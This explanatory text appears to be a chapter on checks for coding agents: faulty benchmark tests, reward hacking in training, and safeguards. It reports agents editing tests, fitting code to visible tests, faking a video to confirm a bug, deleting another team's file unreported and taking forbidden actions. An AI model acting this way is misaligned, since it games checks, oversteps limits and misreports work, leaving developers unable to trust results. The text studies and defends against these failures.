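All these figures assume that attempts at the same task are independent and that the check is equally likely to err on any wrong attempt. Real attempts are more alike. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a maths problem 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten independent attempts would solve 96% of them. Using the measured rate for each problem lowers that to 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The example roughly allows for this difference by including easy and hard tasks, but it doesn't account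 for an agent that repeats the same mistake or uses the check's error messages to improve its next attempt.

The check's errors can also be concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose the tests for one task in ten accept everything, while the tests for the other nine never accept a wrong result. The overall false accept rate is still 10%, and 76% of results accepted after one attempt are correct, as before. But in the unlimited loop, about 92% of accepted results would be correct instead of 50%, although most hard tasks would take around 100 attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect they measured. Finding and fixing the worst tests may therefore be enough.

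### Correct work that the tests reject

False rejects can be concentrated in a few tasks too. If a test requires a function name that the specification never mentions, it will reject almost every correct solution, however often the agent tries. Such tests were common in the 138 difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI re-examined for its February 2026 audit. OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved any of these tasks in 64 attempts.

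| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |
| Total | 59.4% |

The audit found 82 faulty tasks in total, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty, even though experts had reviewed every task before the benchmark's release. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover 362 of the tasks.

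One task with overly strict tests came from pylint, a project that analyses Python code. A user wanted its diagram tool to read type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer who added this wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. The name isn't in the request, so a working solution that doesn't happen to use it fails before any test runs.

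The example of unstated features came from the mathematics library sympy. One of its functions finds solutions to *xⁿ* = *a* (mod *p*), which means that the two sides leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. When *a* is a multiple of *p*, 0 is a solution, but the function left it out. A developer fixed this together with two other problems, and the tests cover all three. The task describes only the missing zero, so an agent that fixes only that problem fails the tests.

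Agents sometimes passed tests like these because they remembered the original code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that was not clearly specified in the task. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had introduced this parameter around version 4.1. Such a pass depends on the model's training data and is weak evidence of programming ability.

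Eight months before the audit, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated for Epoch AI, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They reviewed 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best agents had solved and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two agents had solved raises the estimate to 10%. They judged strictly to find an upper bound, but OpenAI's minimum was well above it. OpenAI chose its tasks differently and had at least six engineers review each one, so its reviewers probably noticed problems that a smaller review missed.

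OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of these tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Codex-based agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed a view before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1% of the benchmark.

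The faults fell into four categories:

- The tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't specify.
- The prompt leaves out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- The tests cover too little, so incomplete work can pass.
- The prompt is misleading and directs the agent towards the wrong behaviour.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project in which the prompt asked for one space but the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the prompt would fail.

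OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and did not name a replacement. The audit probably understates the number of false accepts. The engineers named low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. But when Lu and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra judge 150 of Terra's attempts at 50 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the official tests had accepted 40% of the attempts Astra judged wrong and rejected 32.5% of those it judged correct. These rates depend on another model's judgement, but they suggest that tests can miss many wrong solutions without looking inadequate to a reviewer.

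### A checklist for benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues used faults like these to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part covers whether an agent can complete a task only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and another covers whether a pass means the task is done. A third covers reporting, such as publishing the tests and stating known flaws. The team assessed ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had faults in the tasks, seven had faults in the checks, and none met every reporting criterion.

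They also measured how far some of the faults distorted scores:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Some checks only look for the right text somewhere in the reply, so an agent can list every possible answer | up to 40% too high |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers given to a program but not their arrangement in memory | about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Checks ignore irrelevant extra text, and a model grader accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
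| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites. In one kind of attack, the agent makes the database pause with the command SLEEP and learns something from the delay. The check looked for the word SLEEP in the database's log, so an agent could pass without making the database pause. Correcting this and other faults reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

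Other benchmarks have started to use the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), for example, goes through the items and names the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its own main gap. A team with an ordinary check doesn't need the whole list, but several items are useful. The developer should try an empty answer and one that lists every possibility, and confirm that the agent changed nothing it was supposed to leave alone. The developer should also investigate unexpected results in trial runs. If an agent fails easy tasks but passes hard ones, the easy tasks may be impossible as written, and the hard ones may have a shortcut.

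## When an agent passes the check without doing the task

A shortcut is only one of the ways an agent can pass a check with work that nobody wanted. Apart from wrong results that pass by luck, there are three:

- The check omits a requirement, and the agent omits it too, in good faith.
- The agent fits its work to the tests it can see, and the work fails on other inputs.
- The agent knows that it is breaking a rule or ignoring the request, and does so anyway to make the check pass.

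In the customer merge, an agent that never builds the undo feature because no test undoes a merge has made an honest omission. An agent that adjusts its code until the six test records come out right, without working out the general rule, has overfitted. An agent that rewrites the expected output after the developer told it to leave the tests alone has cheated. All the tests pass in each case, but an omission needs a new test, overfitting needs more varied tests, and cheating needs firmer control over what the agent can do.

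### Telling them apart

If no test covers the missing behaviour, the agent had no check to get around, and an honest omission is the most likely explanation. Eisele (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, describes a shopping-cart rule that changed from 30 days to 90. The old tests still passed and every numbered requirement still had its links, but nobody had put the new number into the tests, so an agent that kept the 30-day rule would have passed without cheating.

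An overfitted program fails on some new inputs of the same kind, but so does a program with ordinary bugs. The gap between its scores on the visible and held-out tests helps tell the two apart. A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 95% of the held-out ones probably has a few bugs, while one that passes 98% and 60% has probably been fitted to the visible tests, as Lattner suspected of the C compiler. A fair comparison requires a random split, since otherwise the held-out tests may be harder.

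Showing that an agent cheated takes more evidence, because the agent must have known the rule. The best source is the record of the run, which includes the files the agent changed, the commands it ran and what the model wrote while reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives examples from cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then took those actions. Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

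The institute, AISI, counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. A model reads each full run to look for cheating. It may miss some cases, so AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST also uses a tool to search the records, and people confirm each successful cheat before NIST reports it.

An agent can take a forbidden action without knowing what it is doing. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses three test runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which Claude models reached real organisations' systems through a misconfigured test environment. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, and they carried on as though the real systems were part of the exercise.

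The agent's own account is weak evidence in either direction. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu recalls asking Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug. Codex named one, said a test had confirmed it, and produced a convincing video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu repeated the steps by hand and found that the video came from an artificial browser environment set up to fake the result.

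Another way to get firm evidence is to plant a shortcut and see whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds shortcuts to Terminal-Bench tasks whose use a program can detect, without a person or a model interpreting the record. This method can detect only the planted shortcuts.

### A database that stored nothing

A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves a value under a key, such as a phone number under a customer ID, and later uses the key to retrieve it. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that had to make one faster. Its version handled about six times as many requests per second and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values.

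The benchmark generated its test values from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. In simplified form, the agent's program worked like this:

1. The benchmark saved a value under key 17, and the program ignored it.
2. The benchmark asked for key 17, and the program used the seed to calculate what the value must have been.
3. The two values matched, so the test passed.

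A shop that saved a customer's phone number with this program would get back whatever the program calculated from the key. The agent had given up more than durability, the guarantee that stored data survives a crash, because its program never stored any data.

Krentsel and colleagues identify two faults. The requirements did not state that the store must keep whatever values clients supply, and the test values were predictable, unlike real data. They point out that few people would think to write down such a requirement, and add, "certainly we didn't!" Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, similarly notes that agents lack much of the business context that experienced employees take for granted.

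The missing sentence and its test could look like the first row below. Durability needs a sentence of its own.

| Sentence in the prose | Test | Faulty program it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The store returns the last value saved under each key, whatever that value is | Save 10,000 unpredictable values, then read them all back | One that calculates values instead of storing them |
| Once the store confirms a save, the value survives a crash | Save values, stop the program abruptly, restart it and read them back | One that keeps values only in memory |

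If each value has 16 random bytes, the chance of guessing one is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸. The speed test should use random values like these too, because a program could otherwise store data properly during the correctness tests and skip the work while its speed is being measured.

Unpredictable values would have exposed this shortcut even without the new sentence. The sentence is still worth adding, because a reviewer needs something to compare the program with, and the next person to write a benchmark may choose predictable values again. In another of Krentsel and colleagues' cases, an agent had to balance the work among the "experts", or specialised parts, of an AI model, and it improved the score by sending some of them no work. Better data would not have helped here. The specification lacked a sentence saying that every expert must receive some work.

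Krentsel and colleagues call both cases reward hacking, a term they use whether or not the agent meant to deceive. In the database case, there was no written rule about storing values. That omission left room for overfitting, and it means the result is not evidence that the agent knowingly broke a rule.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) studied what agents do when there is a written rule. It used a model to alter the tests for ordinary coding tasks so that they contradicted the description. One version of each task had a single wrong expected value. For example, a function had to count certain numbers between 10 and 20, and the test expected 3 when the right answer was 2. In the other version, the tests required two incompatible answers for the same input.

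Zhong and colleagues told agents to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were flawed. The altered tests conflicted with the description, so an agent could pass only by violating these instructions. They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and discarded altered SWE-bench tests that the original fix or the unchanged code could pass. Agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions.

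GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value, Claude Sonnet 3.7 passed 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the contest problems with one wrong value. Agents edited the tests or wrote code that treated the tested cases differently from others. They cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code.

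The strict instructions told agents to stop, but the surrounding program kept returning failed submissions for another attempt. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by submitting a phrase requesting human help. The table shows what share of the SWE-bench tasks with incompatible tests each model passed.

| Model | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict instructions and a way out |
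|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | not reported | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | much smaller effect |

These rates are weak evidence of how often agents cheat on tasks they can solve honestly. Some of the passes also may not have been deliberate. In one run, Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using outdated option names. An altered test expected the old name to take priority, and the model complied, citing "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

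### How often current models cheat

Those models all have successors. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. For reward hacking, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated while doing ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The result would have passed a check that measured only free space.

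| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order of models with similar scores means little, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The average, like StrongDM's satisfaction score, can also hide a single scenario in which a model always cheats. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

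In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more. The tracker's results are more hopeful, with Opus 5.5 well below Opus 5 and the Gemini 4 models far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. The two tests measure different things, so comparing them can't be used to measure how much any company has improved since 2025. But how much protection a check needs now depends heavily on the choice of model.

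Test tampering is a small part of what users complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A model sorted the reports into overlapping categories. About 43% concern agents that did more than the user asked, 6.0% reward hacking, and 1.2% test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and users are less likely to notice a cheat if all the tests pass.

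### Hiding some of the tests

Hiding the tests reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench to nearly zero, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. An agent that can't see a test can't run it, read the error and correct its code, so hiding every test removes much of the benefit of working in a loop.

A common compromise is to show the agent most of the tests and hold back a random share. If an overfitted merge gives the wrong result for 20% of ordinary customer lists, ten held-out lists would catch it 89% of the time. If it fails on only 5% of lists, the chance falls to 40%, and catching it reliably takes more lists or a property test that generates them.

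Held-out tests also become less useful once a developer shows the agent the ones it failed, because the agent can fit its code to those too. Telling the agent which rule it broke, such as the rule for equal dates, reveals less than showing it the exact records, but the developer still needs new cases for the final check.

The requirements themselves have to stay visible to the agent. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o wrote configurations for cloud services, and a program checked them against a policy. After a round of repairs, 14 tasks still failed the policy check, but 11 of them passed when the model could read the policy. Like the pylint tests, the policy required particular names that the prompt never mentioned.

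### Tests the agent cannot edit, from another author

Telling an agent not to edit the tests is a weak safeguard. The ImpossibleBench prompts included this instruction in capital letters, yet editing tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on tasks with incompatible tests. A stronger safeguard is to have the check restore its own copy of the tests before it runs. This preserved the agents' performance on solvable tasks and worked especially well on Opus 4.1. It was less effective against models that left the tests alone and wrote code tailored to pass them.

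The drawback is that an agent can't correct a test that is wrong. A person has to approve each correction, and these may be frequent in a project whose requirements are still changing. The agent can keep its own tests in another folder and edit those freely.

Using different authors for the code and the tests mainly guards against honest mistakes. Osmani warns that agents pick test examples that fit their own logic, and in SpecGuardBench, agents' checks often accepted faults in code the agents had seen. It is not known how much a separate test author reduces deliberate cheating.

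A second agent uses more tokens, and somebody has to settle its disagreements with the first. Krentsel and colleagues add that reviewers working from the same incomplete requirements may overlook the same omission. For the customer merge, an hour with someone from support, who knows which customers share an address, would probably help more than a third or fourth agent.

### Giving the agent an acceptable way to fail

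The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the prompt. On contest problems with incompatible tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of runs under loose instructions. When the prompt told it to question the tests, and to stop and explain if they contradicted the description, it cheated in 1%. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The change made no significant difference to scores on the original problems.

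In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work, 33% cheated. The instruction "Make the tests pass" similarly implies that passing is enough. A developer who wants a merge to work should ask for that and describe the tests as one way to check it.

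An agent that is allowed to stop and ask for help will sometimes give up on a task it could have finished. Zhong and colleagues found this loss relatively small. If 5 tasks in 100 have contradictory tests and GPT-5 behaves as it did in their experiment, this option prevents about two false passes. If it also leads the agent to abandon three good tasks, the option hurts more tasks than it helps, but the developer can see the three requests for help and would not have seen the two false passes. Somebody has to read those requests promptly, or the work waits.

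Retries involve a similar trade-off. Across all the models, allowing several submissions instead of one raised the pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised the cheating rate on tasks with incompatible tests from 33% to 38%. The extra 3 points may be useful to a team that trusts its tests, but a low limit on submissions is better for a team that often finds faults in them.

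### Reviewing the result against the prose

A reviewer can still compare a passing result with the description. Anyone who read "store this value" beside the database code would have noticed that nothing was stored. But this review takes up time that automated checks were supposed to save, so teams tend to give the job to a model.

Zhong and colleagues tested how well that works by having two models look for cheating in runs that had passed impossible tasks. Both caught 86% to 89% of the cases on contest problems. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Opus 4 missed the change for "backward compatibility", for example, because the explanation sounded reasonable. Newer models would presumably do better, but a reviewer that reads the agent's justification can still be persuaded by it.

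When agents share their work, how a team handles a cheat after catching it also matters. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, and 34% still did so when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. A team can remove rejected cheats from the shared record, but the other agents then lose a warning about what not to do.

For requirements that no program can check, Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, has the agent file a record of the inputs it relied on and its reasons for thinking the requirement is met. An automatic check then confirms the file exists and the inputs are still accurate. The check can't judge the reasons, but other agents can reread them later, and a better model may find something the first one missed.

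In the shopping cart case, if the evidence file had listed the 30-day rule as an input, changing it to 90 days would have made the check fail, and the agent would have had to look at the tests again. The method adds files to maintain, and somebody still has to read a few of them because an agent can write a persuasive reason for a bad decision.

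## Using a check as the reward in training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the result of a check as the reward, the number that training tries to increase. An agent that passes a check without doing the task correctly usually spoils one piece of work, but training a model on the same check can teach it to repeat the trick on later tasks.

### From verdicts to training

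Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of a common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), into four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same task.
2. The check scores each answer, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
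4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight versions of the customer merge and two pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing version has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Training can therefore make good answers more frequent, but only if the model sometimes produces them.

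Mathematics and programming came first because a program can compare a number with an answer key, or run code against tests, thousands of times without human help. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the approach popular in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, credit Junxiao Song with proposing GRPO and introducing rule-based rewards for mathematics. The team at first avoided using neural networks as graders because such a grader "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process", as quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). DeepSeek added model graders for helpfulness and safety only in a later stage, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

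Checks in mathematics also tend to make the safer error, rejecting correct answers rather than accepting wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and report that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct. The checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics, often because of the answers' format, and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions.

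### How random errors weaken the signal

Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct, *a* the false accept rate and *b* the false reject rate. An answer can earn a reward by being correct and passing, which has probability *p*(1 − *b*), or by being wrong and passing, which has probability (1 − *p*)*a*. The expected reward is the sum:

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

Suppose the check passes a wrong answer with probability *a* = 0.1 and rejects a correct one with probability *b* = 0.2, and the true success rate *p* is 0.3. The average reward is then *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p* = 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.31. This is almost equal to the true success rate, which makes the check look better than it is, because 7 of every 31 rewards go to wrong answers.

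If the model improves from 30% to 40% correct, the expected reward rises from 0.31 to 0.38, so a 10-point improvement appears as 7 points. The constant *a* drops out because training compares each answer with its group's average. The remaining signal is proportional to 1 − *a* − *b*, which statisticians call Youden's index, or *J*. When *J* is positive, correct answers receive higher rewards on average and gradually replace wrong ones. When *J* is 0, the reward contains no information about correctness, and when it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

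Rad and colleagues trained a small model to write Python with deliberately corrupted verdicts, and learning did reverse at *J* = 0. Their theory predicts that a positive *J* below 1 only slows learning. Real training has a limited budget, so slower learning can still mean a worse model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with correct verdicts. At *J* = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejects and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

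How random errors are grouped also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reversed every verdict in a random 20% of groups of answers. The model lost less than 1 point on average, though a loss of almost 3 is consistent with the data. Flipping individual verdicts 10% of the time lowered the score by 3 to 4.7 points, in experiments with only one or two runs each. Flipping a single verdict also changes the average and spread used to score the other answers in the group, an effect the formula leaves out.

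### When a wrong answer pays better

The formula also assumes that the check is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. But a weak set of tests accepts the same faulty program every time. Suppose the model finds a kind of wrong answer that passes with probability *f*. Producing it pays better than trying to solve the task when

*f* > *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*

Honest work earned 0.31 in the example, so a shortcut that passes 60% of the time earns nearly twice as much. Honest work earns more than this shortcut only if the model solves more than (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 71%, of its tasks. A shortcut that passes more than 80% of the time earns more than solving every task correctly, because the check rejects a fifth of correct answers. Reducing false rejects therefore weakens the incentive to cheat, as well as rewarding correct answers more fairly.

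The model still has to find the shortcut by chance while writing answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They altered a correct check so that it also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. With the unaltered check, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64.3%. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model began writing Python-like code followed by an invented output.

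Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing a given phrase would have under a correct check. A common phrase that tends to accompany wrong answers makes the model collapse, while one that accompanies right answers usually halts progress. A rare phrase that accompanies wrong answers tends to disappear before the model can exploit it. The check's initial error rate predicts these effects poorly. A check that accepted near misses on one side of the right answer did more damage than one that accepted them on both sides, although it made fewer errors at the start.

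### Why studies of noisy checks disagree

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier reports that models learn well from wrong answer keys. At least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were right. After removing those, they found that training on wrong keys lowered accuracy by 8% to 10% compared with training on clean ones. Ordinary human mistakes in a set of database queries lowered accuracy by 5% to 12%. The wrong keys in the mathematics experiment came from a model's own mistakes, so unlike random flips of the reward, they rewarded errors that the model was already inclined to make.

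Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found much less harm from weak tests. Zhang trained small models on the same programming tasks, using either the original three or so tests per task or about 105 generated ones. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained on them did only 0.20 points worse on new tasks. About half of the false accepts in the main experiment were real bugs, and the rest were mostly doubtful cases or faults in the stricter tests. The untrained model had made the same mistakes, and training did not make them more common. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps, so the result is only weak reassurance about larger models.

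One possible explanation is the number of tasks on which the same mistake passes. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems and varied how many of them accepted the same wrong answer. When only one did, wrong answers fell from 12.8% of rewarded answers to 2.5%, because the other 63 problems penalised that answer. When all 64 accepted it, the average rose to 16.0%, though individual runs ranged from 2% to 56%. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart, so a developer should first fix the mistakes that pass on many tasks.

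Errors can also depend on what the check leaves out. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a model explain why a computer system allowed or blocked a request. One check tested only whether the reasons given were sufficient. The model learned to list eight reasons when only three mattered, and its score reached 0.94 while the true quality of its explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Another check tested only whether the model had correctly said "allow" or "block". Nearly every answer passed, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps.

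Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each check ranked the worse of two explanations higher. The error rate was 21% for the check for sufficiency and 50%, no better than chance, for the check based only on the decision. A team can run the same test on a few dozen pairs of results where it already knows which is better.

### Why a rising reward proves little

Suppose training raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 70%, while the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones grows from 10% to 45%. The reward rises, but the share of all answers that are correct falls from 45% to 38.5%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the training record alone is not enough to detect this drop. If the check gives the same verdicts, the record is the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are wrong. Someone therefore has to judge a sample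 of accepted answers by other means.

Occasionally using a better check during training helps, but not always enough. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment, a correct check every tenth step kept a model from getting stuck. Preventing collapse took a correct check every second step, and even then the model usually kept producing the word that passed the faulty check.

Even a real improvement doesn't prove that the check supplied useful information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) studies models that improve when rewards are random. In the best-known case, which Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised one model's mathematics score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Training a second copy of the model on random rewards is a useful comparison.

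### Ways to write a reward

A reward can take several forms besides a pass or fail at the end. Suppose an agent must back up the customer database before it merges any records.

| Form | Suited to | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Formula over the current situation and action | Amounts, such as −10 for each customer lost | Rules about earlier events, unless the situation records them |
| Temporal-logic statement | Order and prohibitions over a whole run | Which of two permitted runs is better |
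| Reward machine | Stages, loops and partial credit | Comparisons of counts with no upper limit |
| Rubric scored by a model | Qualities a reader can judge, such as clarity | Anything its criteria leave out |
| Preference model learned from comparisons | Qualities people recognise but can't define | A guarantee that a firm rule always holds |

Temporal logic adds words such as "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. The backup rule becomes "no merge until a backup, and eventually a merge". A complete run either satisfies this rule or doesn't, so an agent that makes the backup and then crashes before merging gets no credit.

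A reward machine can give credit for each stage. Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe it as a finite set of stages with rules for moving between them:

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | Backup finishes | Backed up | 0.2 |
| No backup | Merge | Failed | −1 |
| Backed up | Merge | Done | 1 |

A reward machine can give the same action a reward of 1 or −1 depending on what happened before. But because it has a fixed number of stages, it can't verify that an agent closed as many database connections as it opened if the number of connections has no limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) explains that the machine also needs a separate function to detect events. If that function counts an empty file as a backup, the agent can earn the full reward without backing up any data.

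A Markov reward depends only on the current situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies (ways of behaving), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of runs. It proves that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Suppose an agent sets up server A and then server B, and can install version 1 or 2 on each. Either version is acceptable as long as the servers match. Installing version 1 on server B must then earn more than installing version 2 if server A has version 1, and less if server A has version 2. No Markov reward can meet both conditions unless the description of the situation on server B includes the version on server A. Abel and colleagues also give efficient procedures that find a suitable reward for a given task or show that none exists.

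A check that reads the whole record of a run avoids this limit, because the record includes both versions. But scoring each run separately still can't require variety across runs. If a company wants half of its customers to get one design and half another, an even mix receives the average of the two designs' rewards, which is never more than the reward for always producing the design with the higher reward.

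### What the theory of reward hacking rules out

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the reward used in training a proxy for the true one. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and *J*₂(π) its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

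A proxy is hackable if it scores one policy above another while the true reward ranks them the opposite way. In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Any difference in proxy score is then at least 1 point, and the kitchen, worth only 1 point, can at most cancel it out.

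Allowing the robot to act at random changes this. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns 1 from both rewards. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90% of the time, earns 0.9 from the proxy but 1.9 from the owner's reward, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every randomised policy is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Safe and useful proxies do exist for finite sets of policies, under a mild condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added when it corrected the original theorem.

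The theorem therefore means that nobody can guarantee that raising an incomplete reward won't make things worse. It doesn't predict that training will find a harmful policy, and a single pair of policies that nobody would use is enough to make a reward hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, in which hacking occurs when the trained policy earns less true reward than the policy the developers started with. By that standard, a model that solves more tasks but also exploits a few bad tests isn't reward hacking, though a developer would still want to repair the tests.

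### Treating a written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat its reward as an observation about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in the setting the designer had in mind. By Bayes' rule,

P(intent | written reward, setting) ∝ P(written reward | intent, setting) × P(intent)

The first factor on the right assumes that the designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in that setting. Suppose a shop rewards an agent for each pair of records it merges that have the same e-mail address, and no two people in the trial data share an address. The reward is equally consistent with an intention to merge records with the same address and an intention to merge records of the same person. These intentions conflict if the real data include couples who share an address. An agent that only maximised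 its reward would merge the couples' records, while one that reasoned about the designer's intent would leave them separate or ask.

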